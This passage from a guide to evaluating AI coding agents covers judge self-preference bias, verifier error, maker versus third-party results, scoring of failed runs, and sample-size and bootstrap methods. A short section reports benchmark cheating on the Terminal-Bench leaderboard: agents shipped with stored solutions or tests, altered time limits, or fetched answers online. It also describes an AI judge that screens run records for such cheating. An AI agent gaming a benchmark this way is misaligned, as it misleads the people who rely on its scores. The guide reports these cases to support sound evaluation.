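Studies disagree about how large this bias is. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers even after controlling for quality. Some older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded nine models' answers to cybersecurity tasks that GPT-5.4 had graded first. The two judges agreed on 99.6 percent of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 gained only 0.22 points from grading itself. However, some of those tasks were true-or-false questions, which leave far less room for preference than judging the quality of a large patch, so a team should measure the bias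 on its own tasks.

Hiding the agents' names is easy but may not help much. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that it removed only about 8 percent of the judges' preference for their own answers. At that rate, a five-point bias would fall only to 4.6 points. The judges seem to prefer something in the answers themselves, whether or not they can tell who wrote them.

Using judges from several model families limits how much any one family's bias can affect the scores. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026), a benchmark of bug-fixing conversations, has one model write each verdict and lets a model from another company rewrite it before it counts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 swap these roles between tasks. Test results take precedence, and the models decide only what the tests leave open.

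As reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4 percent of the decisions it checked and Opus 5 rewrote 25.4 percent. The gap shows that the two models apply different standards, so a benchmark with a single judge may give different results if the judge changes. It doesn't show which model was right more often, and some rewrites changed only the next message to the agent. Even judges from different companies can share a preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

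Judges can also make the same mistakes as each other. If three judges are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97 percent of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, the vote is no more accurate than one judge.

To find out how often a judge is wrong, a team needs labels from people. Plain agreement can make a poor judge look good when most runs are acceptable. In an example from Jarmak, a person and a judge both accept 85 of 100 runs, both reject 5 and disagree on 10. They agree 90 percent of the time, but each accepts 90 runs, so chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

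kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

People disagree too. Two of Luo's co-authors independently sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate and unearned ones. They agreed on 87 percent, but their kappa was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. When they used three categories, they agreed on 31 runs, and the team's judge models matched their answers on all 31. These were probably the easier cases, and a perfect score on so few runs is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 9 percent.

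The labelled sample should contain enough defective runs to measure how often the judge catches them. If 2 percent of runs are defective, a random sample of 100 will include about two, so missing one changes the judge's detection rate from 100 to 50 percent. Jarmak's example instead takes 40 runs each of routine, borderline and defective work, then weights the results by how common each kind is. For a comparison, the sample should include runs from both agents, and the labellers shouldn't know which agent produced which run.

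### What scoring errors do to a lead

A verifier's sensitivity is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong solutions it rejects. If an agent truly solves a share p of its runs, its measured score is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

An agent's measured pass rate includes both correct work that the verifier accepts and wrong work that it accepts by mistake. If both agents face the same error rates, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, that factor is 0.85, so an agent with a true lead of 8 points still leads, but by 6.8 points.

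Unequal error rates are more serious because they can create a lead between equally good agents. Suppose A and B both truly solve 60 percent of their runs, and the verifier's specificity is 95 percent for both. The verifier accepts 95 percent of A's correct solutions but only 90 percent of B's, perhaps because its tests require names that A's model tends to use.

- A scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59 percent.
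- B scores 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 56 percent.

Undetected cheating mostly lowers a scorer's specificity, the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. If both agents solve 60 percent of tasks, and the scorer accepts 90 percent of each agent's correct solutions but rejects 95 percent of A's incorrect ones and only 85 percent of B's, A scores 56 percent and B scores 60 percent. More runs would make B's false lead look more certain.

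If a team knows the error rates, it can work back to the true share:

p = (measured score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For B in the first example, this gives (0.56 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 60 percent. But the correction depends on how accurately the error rates are estimated. If people identify 100 of B's solutions as correct and the verifier accepts 90 of them, the estimated sensitivity has a standard error of 3 points. That alone adds an error of about 2 points to the corrected score, nearly as large as the false lead. Repairing a faulty verifier and regrading the saved work is usually better than correcting the scores.

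What counts as a correct solution depends on the claim being made. A verifier can judge very accurately whether a patch fixes the reported bug, but much less accurately whether maintainers would merge it.

### Results from the maker and from others

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

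Tables in launch documents often mix results from different set-ups. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models reran the comparison models under one set-up. Twenty-two copied some or all of the comparison models' scores from other reports, and eight included some evaluation by a third party.

Epoch AI found that most of the scores companies reported on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, closely matched its own runs, so makers' scores aren't necessarily exaggerated. But a company has many more choices to make when it tests a coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder. These choices allow the kind of one-sided launch table that Marie describes, even if every number in it is true.

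Terminal-Bench's leaderboard has had more serious problems with results submitted by makers. One company had changed the time limits for its agent, OB-1. OB-1 again scored highest when rerun with the correct limits, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). The maintainers later removed OB-1 because its program contained stored solutions. They also removed Pilot, an agent whose set-up included the tests. Its maker described this as an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, had fetched solutions from the internet in several runs, which the maintainers rescored to zero.

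Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every passing run. An AI judge checks these records for cheating, and submitters can challenge its findings. This check works even when the agent's maker does the runs, provided that the records are complete. Makers can also check their own results this way. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, a judge checked all the runs for cheating, and the developers reviewed its findings by hand. They reported no significant problem, though outsiders would need the transcripts to confirm this.

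Makers can reasonably reply that they know best how to run their agents. An outsider may choose a poor setting, miss an update or provide too little memory, and then blame the agent for the result. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and the models' scores rose significantly. Its earlier scores had therefore understated what the models could do.

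This is a good reason to let makers help configure their agents, but not to let them do the scoring. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a guide from OpenAI on setting up Codex. Each maker could supply its settings by a fixed date, without seeing the hidden tasks, and the evaluator could then run and score both agents. If one maker gets to correct its settings after a trial run, the other should get the same chance.

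Outside evaluators can also depend on the companies that make the agents. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies help pay for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard experiments. A published comparison should disclose who paid, who chose the settings and who could stop publication, although neither arrangement shows that a result is wrong.

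Outsiders can check much less when the agent's maker also owns the benchmark. Ganhotra gives the example of Cursor, which announced its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench.

### One set of rules for failed runs

Runs that end badly also need a scoring rule, and it should be the same for both agents. These rules are reasonable defaults:

| What happened | How to score it |
|---|---|
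| The agent's harness or the code it delivered crashed | Failure |
| The machine or the model service failed | Repeat the run |
| The agent reached the time or cost limit | Failure, unless the plan says to grade the files it left |
| The model refused the task | Failure, with refusals also reported separately |
| The tests give different results on the same files | Repair the tests and regrade both agents' saved work |
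| The run broke a rule | Failure, with violations also reported separately |

The first two rows can be hard to tell apart. If a harness crashes because the container lacks a common package, the fault is in the environment. The team should repair the container and repeat that task with both agents, since the repair might also help the agent that didn't crash.

Counting refusals as failures instead of leaving them out can change which agent wins, as it can with crashes. Claude Fable 5.1 refused some tasks in *UserSWE*, and Wu and colleagues counted them as unresolved. This suits a buyer, who needs the work done. To support a claim about skill alone, the team can also report the result on tasks that neither agent refused.

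A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Even rare errors add up when every test has to pass. If a task has 50 tests and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of failing at random, a correct patch will fail 22 percent of the time. Running the tests many times on the reference solution before the study will reveal most flaky tests.

Regrading only the failed runs is a poor remedy for a flaky test, because it can turn failures into passes but never the reverse. It also gives more extra chances to pass to the agent that failed more often. If the team can't repair the test, it can grade every saved patch three times, including those that passed, and use the majority result. This needs no new agent runs.

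Some exclusions will still need a person's judgment, and that person shouldn't know which agent made the run or whether it passed. Removing the agent's name from a transcript may not be enough, since the names of its tools can reveal the harness. A script can instead give the reviewer only the error message, the time and the state of the machine. Luo and colleagues describe an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 in which Cursor hid the verifier's result from the auditor.

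When a whole task is unusable, the team should drop it for both agents and estimate how much this could change the result. Leaving out the 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Epoch AI excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9 to 59.8 percent. But two agents tied on the other 484 tasks could differ by up to 3.2 points on all 500, if one solved all 16 excluded tasks and the other solved none.

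## Deciding how many tasks and runs are needed

Even a fair comparison can be too small to detect the difference a team cares about. The team can check this before the first run by estimating the few quantities that the likely chance error depends on.

### Two sources of chance error

Suppose agent A solves task i with probability a_i and agent B solves it with probability b_i. The true gap on that task is a_i − b_i, and the team wants to know the average gap over all tasks of this kind.

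The observed gap can be wrong because the benchmark's tasks happen to suit one agent. Let D be the variance of the true gap across tasks. If agent A is 17 percentage points better than agent B on half of all tasks and 11 points worse on the other half, the average gap is 3 points and D is 0.14², or about 0.02. A benchmark with too many tasks of the first kind would show a larger gap.

The observed gap also varies by chance from run to run. A single run of A on task i has variance a_i(1 − a_i). Let V_A be the average of this variance over all tasks, and V_B the same average for B. Averaging K runs per task divides both variances by K.

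For n tasks with K runs per agent on each, the variance of the estimated difference is therefore

[D + (V_A + V_B)/K] / n.

Miller derives the same formula in different notation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the part from D "data noise" and the part from the runs "prediction noise". Adding tasks reduces both, but adding runs reduces only the prediction noise.

The running example uses D = 0.02 and V_A = V_B = 0.10. With V = 0.10, an agent's score would have a standard deviation of √(0.10/500), or 1.4 percentage points, between full passes over 500 tasks. This is close to the 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues typically found on SWE-bench Verified. With one run per task, the sum in square brackets is 0.22, of which 0.20 is prediction noise. With five runs per task, the sum falls to 0.06.

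### The gain from pairing

If A and B attempted different samples of tasks, one of them could get the harder sample. Some tasks are easy and others almost impossible, so this would add a lot of error. When both agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores and mostly cancels out when the team subtracts one from the other. In symbols,

D = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b),

where Var(a) is the variance of A's success probability across tasks, and the covariance, Cov(a, b), is large when the two agents find the same tasks hard.

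Suppose both agents in the running example solve about half the tasks. A single pass-or-fail result then has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Run-to-run variation accounts for 0.10 of that, so Var(a) and Var(b) are each 0.15. These add up to 0.30 if the agents are tested on separate samples of tasks, but sharing tasks reduces that term to D = 0.02. At five runs per task, the sum in brackets is 0.34 without pairing and 0.06 with it, so the unpaired comparison would need nearly six times as many tasks.

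Pairing helps less when there is only one run per task, because it doesn't cancel the randomness in each run. The sum is then 0.50 without pairing and 0.22 with it, which implies a correlation of 0.56 between the two agents' single-run results. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, so the correlation in this example is realistic.

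Wang shows how pairing and repetition work together on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of the problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points if the analysis uses neither method, about 8 points if it uses either one alone, and between 2 and 4 points if it uses both.

### From chance error to the number of tasks

A difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, bad luck would push the observed one below that threshold half the time. A study's power is its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80 percent. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20 percent of the time, so the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.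 Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × [D + (V_A + V_B)/K] / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference in pass@1. For a difference of 3 points (Δ = 0.03), the running example gives these numbers:

| Runs per task | D + (V_A + V_B)/K | Tasks | Total runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 1,916 | 1,916 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1,045 | 2,090 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 523 | 2,615 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 348 | 3,480 |
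| Unlimited | 0.02 | 174 | – |

Raising the power to 90 percent changes 7.84 to 10.5, which adds about a third.

Most teams use an existing benchmark, so they can't choose n freely. They can instead calculate the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting:

2.8 × √([D + (V_A + V_B)/K] / n).

The next table gives it in percentage points for benchmarks the size of Terminal-Bench 4.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified.

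| Runs per task | 66 tasks | 89 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

With 89 tasks and Terminal-Bench's usual five runs, the team can reliably detect a difference of about 7.3 points. Adding more runs could not bring this below about 4.2 points. In one example, Miller assumes a much larger D of 1/9 and finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even with no run-to-run variation. He suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

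A study that is too small can also exaggerate the difference between agents. With 89 tasks and five runs, the standard error is 2.6 points, so an observed difference must be at least 5.1 points to be significant. If A is truly 3 points better, the study has about a 21 percent chance of finding a significant lead for A, and any such lead will overstate A's advantage by at least 2 points.

The same formula applies to a claim that A is no worse than B, with Δ as the distance between the true difference and the margin. If the agents are equally good and the margin is 3 points, 523 tasks with five runs give an 80 percent chance that the 95 percent interval stays above −3. If A is one point worse, Δ is 2 points, and the team needs about 1,176 tasks.

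### Why other studies ask for fewer tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes nine full passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. In the table above, by contrast, even unlimited passes over 500 tasks can't reliably detect a 1-point difference. The results differ because Bjarnason and colleagues treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so their calculation leaves out D.

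Their formula uses σ, the standard deviation between full passes by one agent:

passes per agent = 2 × 7.84 × σ² / Δ².

With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points this gives 8.8, which rounds up to nine. It is the planning formula with D set to zero, since σ² is V/n. A σ of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to V = 0.1125, slightly more than in the running example. Adding D = 0.02 back in shows how much the wider claim costs:

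| True difference | Passes, for a claim about these 500 tasks | Passes, for a claim about all similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2 |
| 3 points | 4 | 7 |
| 2 points | 9 | 41 |
| 1 point | 36 | Impossible with 500 tasks |

For a 1-point difference and the wider claim, the team would need at least 1,568 tasks, however often it ran them.

The number of passes also depends on the agent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes two passes at the lowest standard deviation they observed (0.7 points) and 13 at the highest (1.8 points). These calculations assume that the team already knows the standard deviation, which it can't estimate reliably from only two passes.

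The earlier plan for the team with the $30 failures called for five runs on each of 500 tasks and a claim about only those tasks. If V = 0.10 and the true lead is 2 points, five runs per task give a 61 percent chance of a significant result, and eight give 80 percent. The team also decided to switch only if the estimated lead was at least 2 points. If the true lead is exactly 2 points, the estimate will fall below that threshold about half the time, however many runs the team does.

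Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task with a continuous score, so their claim is also about a fixed task. They calculate the runs needed per agent as 16 × (standard deviation/gap)², which is the same formula with 2 × 7.84 rounded up to 16. On the flight-delay task, GLM-5.3 Flash had a typical standard deviation of 0.0104 between runs. The widest gap between harnesses was 0.0039 with that model, which would take about 113 runs per agent to detect, and 0.0067 with the larger GLM-5.3, which would take about 39. With their 52 runs per agent, they could reliably detect gaps of about 0.006 or more. Even 113 runs would not show which agent is better on other tasks, because a single task provides no information about D.

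### What actual comparisons can detect

*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 84 programming tasks in Roblox Studio, a game editor, with 16 attempts per task. In a paired analysis, the minimum detectable difference was 9.2 points for the median pair of models and ranged from 6.2 to 11.7 points across pairs. In an unpaired analysis, it would have been 18.3 points. The required number of tasks is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so pairing improved sensitivity about as much as using four times as many tasks would have.

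With the running example's values, the same design would have a minimum detectable difference of 5.5 points. Random variation between runs can't explain why the real figure is so much higher, because averaging over 16 attempts makes that variation small even if every task has a 50% chance of success. D must therefore be at least 0.06 for the median pair, three times the value in the example. Even with unlimited attempts, the minimum detectable difference would be at least 7.4 points.

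D is large because the models are good at different tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash solved 51.7 and 51.6 percent, but their success rates differed significantly on 17 of the 84 tasks. One model did better on eight of those and the other on nine. In simulations where paired models had identical success rates, only 0.6 tasks on average showed a significant difference.

For two versions of one model, D can be much smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point and found that the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from the runs. If V_A + V_B is 0.20, D is then 0.20/6², or about 0.006. With five runs per task, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 400 tasks at this D and about 870 if D is 0.06. A developer testing a small change to an agent can therefore use fewer tasks than a buyer comparing products from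 two companies.

The leaders on SWE-bench Verified also tend to solve the same tasks, but the gaps between their scores are tiny. Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring entries in the top 30 typically had different results on 61 of the 500 tasks but total scores only one task apart. With one run per task, the share of tasks with different results is a good estimate of D + V_A + V_B when the agents' scores are close. Here that share is 0.122, which gives a minimum detectable difference of 4.4 points.

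Liu and colleagues estimate that a typical gap between adjacent top-ranked agents would need roughly 26,000 tasks of the same kind to be statistically significant. Their calculation puts the expected result exactly at the significance threshold, so a study of that size would detect the gap only about half the time. Reaching 80 percent power would take about twice as many tasks.

A very small benchmark also limits how small a lead can be and still be significant. If each agent makes one run per task, the test can count only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. When there are five such tasks and A passes all five, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063, which isn't significant. With six, it is 0.031. The smallest lead that can be significant is therefore six tasks, or 12.5 points on the 48 SWE-bench tasks in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), and a lead that small is significant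 only if B never beats A on any task. In simulations based on how often real agents disagreed, 80 percent power required a true difference of 20.7 points.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) gives a similar example. With 60 tasks, a change that fixes 5 percent of them and breaks none would produce a significant result only 7.9 percent of the time, and reaching 80 percent power would take 157 tasks. The planning formula gives 149, so it is reasonably accurate even when only a few tasks have different outcomes.

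### Estimating the inputs from a pilot

Wang's rule of thumb for teams with no data is that, with one run per task, D + V_A + V_B is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the agents' typical score. For 500 tasks, this gives a minimum detectable difference of 6.3 points for agents that score about 50 percent and 2.7 points for agents that score about 95 percent. For neighbouring entries in SWE-bench Verified's top 30, which score around 75 percent, the rule gives 0.19 instead of the observed 0.122, so a team using it would plan for about 50 percent more tasks than it needs.

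A pilot study gives better estimates:

1. Choose a random sample of tasks and run both agents on each task K times, with K at least 2.
2. For each task, let x be the share of A's runs that passed, and calculate x(1 − x) × K/(K − 1). The average over tasks estimates V_A. Do the same for B.
3. For each task, subtract B's share of passes from A's. Calculate the variance of these differences across tasks, then subtract (V_A + V_B)/K. The result estimates D.

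The subtraction in the last step matters because the differences vary by chance even if the agents have identical success rates. In a pilot with 50 tasks and three runs per agent, for example, the differences might have a variance of 0.087 and V_A + V_B might be 0.20. The estimate of D would then be 0.087 − 0.20/3 ≈ 0.020. Without the subtraction, a team would plan for about 1,100 tasks at five runs each instead of 523. Wang tested this correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five answers per problem. Without it, the estimate of D was typically off by about 70 percent even with 2,000 resampled problems, because adding problems doesn't remove the bias.

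A small pilot still gives only a rough estimate of D. With 50 tasks, the variance of 0.087 has a standard error of roughly 0.018, almost as large as the estimate of D. The true D could easily be 0.05, in which case the team would need about 780 tasks at five runs each. The team should plan with a value near the high end of the plausible range, or get a larger sample by using similar agents' published results on individual tasks. An estimate of zero or less means the pilot was too small to measure D, so the team shouldn't plan as if D were zero.

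V can also differ a lot between agents. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) measured it for a small agent that made eight runs on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. V was about 0.05, half the value in the running example. An agent that solves either very few or nearly all of the tasks will usually have a low V.

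A team should set Δ to the smallest difference that would change its decision, and use the pilot only to estimate D, V_A and V_B. The gap observed in the pilot is too imprecise to use as Δ. In the example with 50 tasks, it has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a true gap of 3 points could easily look like 7. A study planned to detect 7 points at five runs per task would have 96 tasks and only about a 22 percent chance of detecting the true gap. Using the largest of several observed gaps has the same problem. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that detecting the widest gap among their six combinations of harness and model would take only about 20 runs of each combination, but caution that choosing the gap after seeing the data overstates it.

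A sample-size calculation from a pilot can also be based on the wrong unit. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a study whose planners treated each pair of runs as an independent observation. They calculated that they needed 55 pairs per model to detect a difference in scores and 92 to detect one in correctness. They ran 468, with 13 repeats on each of 36 tasks. But repeats of a task aren't independent evidence about other tasks, and no one had calculated whether 36 tasks were enough. The paper points out that raising the power would have required more tasks rather than more repeats.

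### More tasks or more runs

When enough tasks are available at no extra cost, a team should run every task in the benchmark once before repeating any. With 500 runs per agent, one run on each of 500 tasks gives a minimum detectable difference of 5.9 points in the running example, while five runs on each of 100 tasks gives 6.9. Random variation between runs adds the same error to both designs, but using more tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks.

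After that, repeating runs is the only way to improve precision without building new tasks. On 66 tasks, going from one run per task to five lowers the minimum detectable difference from 16.2 to 8.4 points, but going from ten to twenty lowers it only from 6.9 to 6.0. Once (V_A + V_B)/K is well below D, further runs have little effect.

Some research suggests that repeated runs are hardly worth doing. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the most variable one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error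 as spending the same budget mostly on new questions.

Both results are about the score of a single model, where differences in difficulty between tasks cause most of the error. Pairing removes most of that error from a comparison, so random variation between runs makes up a larger share of the remaining error. In the running example, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for one agent's score by 23 percent and the interval for the difference between the agents by 70 percent. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested also wrote each program in one step at a low temperature, and agents that work through many steps may vary more.

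If a team has to build its own tasks, repeats become cheap by comparison. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs when measuring one model. For a paired comparison it becomes

K = √( (V_A + V_B)/D × cost of one task / cost of one run of each agent ).

Suppose a new task costs $100 to write and check, and one run of each agent costs $4 in total. The formula gives √(10 × 25), or about 16 runs per task. The table compares the cost of detecting a 3-point difference when the tasks already exist and when the team has to build them.

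| Runs per task | Tasks | Cost with existing tasks | Cost with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,916 | $7,700 | $199,300 |
| 5 | 523 | $10,500 | $62,800 |
| 16 | 283 | $18,100 | $46,400 |
| 50 | 209 | $41,800 | $62,700 |

The cost changes slowly around the best value. Ten runs per task would cost about $48,700 with new tasks, only 5 percent more than 16 runs would, so the team doesn't need a precise estimate of D to choose a sensible number of runs.

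The two agents don't need the same number of runs. Miller's formula allows a different K for each, so the prediction noise becomes V_A/K_A + V_B/K_B. If A costs four times as much per run and the agents vary equally, running B twice as often as A gives the most precise comparison for a given budget, but some of B's runs will then have no matching run of A on the same machine at about the same time.

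A team can also give more runs to the tasks with the most variable results. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses early runs to predict which tasks these are. With an average of 8 to 64 runs per task, it lowered the variance of a model's score by 12.8 to 33.6 percent compared with giving every task the same number. The method reduces only the error that comes from randomness in the runs. A team that does two or three runs per task also has little to base the prediction on. Every task should still count equally in the final score, or the tasks with extra runs will have too much influence.

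## Computing the difference and its uncertainty

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once. A solves 70 and B solves 62. How certain A's eight-point lead is depends on which tasks each agent solved:

| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 55 | 15 |
| A fails | 7 | 23 |

### One run per task

Each task's difference is +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 if both agents had the same result. The average of the 100 differences is (15 − 7)/100 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

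The variance of these differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The squares average 0.22, because 22 tasks have a difference of +1 or −1, so the variance is 0.22 − 0.08² = 0.2136. The formula in Miller divides by n − 1 instead of n, which raises the variance to 0.2158. The standard error is √(0.2158/100), or 4.65 points, so the 95 percent interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 4.65, or −1.1 to 17.1 points.

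A team that ignored the pairing would combine the standard errors of the two scores and get √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 6.7 points. The interval would run from −5.1 to 21.1 points, 44 percent wider than the paired interval from the same data.

The two totals alone are not enough for the paired calculation. Scores of 70 and 62 could also arise if A solved everything that B solved plus eight more tasks, which would be strong evidence for A. They could equally arise if A alone solved 30 tasks and B alone solved 22, which would be weak evidence. The missing information is the correlation between the agents' results, which is 0.52 in the example. With it, a reader can recover the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

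SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

Miller therefore encourages developers to publish the correlation, the paired difference and its standard error alongside the scores.

McNemar's exact test checks the same table without a normal approximation. It uses only the 22 tasks on which the agents had different results. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like 22 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 15 or more heads is 6.7 percent, and the chance of 15 or more tails is the same, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.13. Even a split of 16 to 6 would just miss significance (p = 0.052), and A would need 17 to 5.

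These results don't support the claim that A is better, because two equally good agents would show a gap this large about one time in eight. They don't show that the agents are equally good either, since the interval includes a 17-point lead for A. They support a non-inferiority claim for A if the team chose a three-point margin in advance, because the whole interval lies above −3.

The interval applies to all similar tasks and includes run-to-run variation, since each difference comes from one run of each agent. But a single run per task is not enough to separate variation between runs from variation between tasks. A narrower interval for these 100 tasks alone would need repeated runs.

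### When the interval and the test disagree

The normal calculation gives a p-value of 0.085 for the example, lower than the 0.13 from McNemar's exact test. The results differ because the exact test uses whole-number counts. With 22 differing tasks, it can reject at a 17 to 5 split, where p = 0.017, but not at 16 to 6. The exact test is therefore cautious, with a real false-positive rate of 1.7 percent instead of 5 percent.

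This affected one result in Lewis's comparison of two versions of a harness. With the middle-sized context window, the modified version solved 87 tasks and the basic version solved 76. The modified version solved 20 tasks that the basic version failed, and failed nine that the basic version solved. The exact test gave p = 0.061, just above the usual threshold, but a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 0.6 to 13.0 points, which excludes zero. Both calculations are valid, but the evidence is borderline, so whether the difference counts as significant depends on which method the plan named.

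The methods converge as the number of tasks on which the agents differ grows. Wang shows algebraically that the direct variance calculation, the bootstrap and the sign test (the same coin-toss test as McNemar's when each run passes or fails) give nearly the same answer. They differ by a small term that matters only when the difference between the agents is already large.

### Repeated runs and the task-level bootstrap

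When each agent attempts every task several times, the first step is to average each agent's results within each task. If A passes four of five runs on a task and B passes two of five, the task's difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The calculation is then the same as before, with one difference per task, so 100 tasks with five runs each still give 100 differences, not 500.

The bootstrap replaces the formula for the standard error with simulation:

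1. For each of the n tasks, calculate A's share of passes minus B's.
2. Draw n tasks at random with replacement, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task brings all its runs by both agents.
3. Average the differences of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 averages. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95 percent interval.

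This is the percentile bootstrap. In the 100-task example it gives an interval of about −1 to 17 points, the same as the formula. The random seed should go into the record so that others can reproduce the interval.

A common mistake is to resample individual runs instead of whole tasks. An invented benchmark of five tasks, with 20 runs per agent on each, shows what goes wrong:

| Task | A's passes | B's passes | Difference |
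|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | +80 points |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | +40 points |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | −20 points |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A passes 60 of its 100 runs and B passes 40, so A leads by 20 points. The interval around that lead depends on what the team resamples:

| What is resampled | 95 percent interval | Claim it fits |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs of each agent, ignoring tasks | 6 to 34 points | None |
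| Runs within each task | 12 to 28 points | These five tasks |
| Whole tasks with all their runs | −8 to 56 points | All similar tasks |

Resampling all the runs together amounts to assuming that each agent attempted 100 different tasks, when there were only five. Most of A's lead comes from task 1, and if that task had been replaced by another like task 4, the lead would have been zero. Giving each agent 2,000 runs per task would shrink the first interval to almost nothing, even though there would still be only five tasks. Miller makes the same point about the formula, noting that pooling every answer to every question gives a wrong standard error because answers to the same question aren't independent.

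Resampling runs within each task, the stratified bootstrap that reinforcement learning researchers use, is a sound method for the narrower claim about a fixed benchmark. The team can also calculate the interval directly from the run-to-run variance on each task. Estimating the variance this way is much more precise than estimating it from the agent's total scores over a few full passes. In a simulation that Wang describes, with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the results on each question.

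The bootstrap does not need to resample runs within the tasks it draws. The observed averages already include random variation between runs, so resampling the runs would count that variation twice.

Turkel and colleagues used the task-level bootstrap to compare models on their game-programming tasks. They checked it with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of those that favour each model. The two methods agreed on significance for 75 of the 78 pairs of models. The other three pairs had p-values between 0.03 and 0.08, where a small change in method can move a result across the significance threshold.

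### Swapping the agents' labels

A permutation test produces a p-value from repeated runs without assuming a normal distribution. If the agents are interchangeable, swapping the names A and B on any task only flips the sign of that task's difference. The team shuffles the names many times, each time swapping them on a new random selection of tasks. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

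The five-task benchmark has few enough shuffles to list. Only three tasks have a nonzero difference (80, 40 and −20 points), so there are eight combinations of signs. Four of them give an average at least as far from zero as the observed 20 points, so the p-value is 0.5. A test on the pooled runs would have given 0.004.

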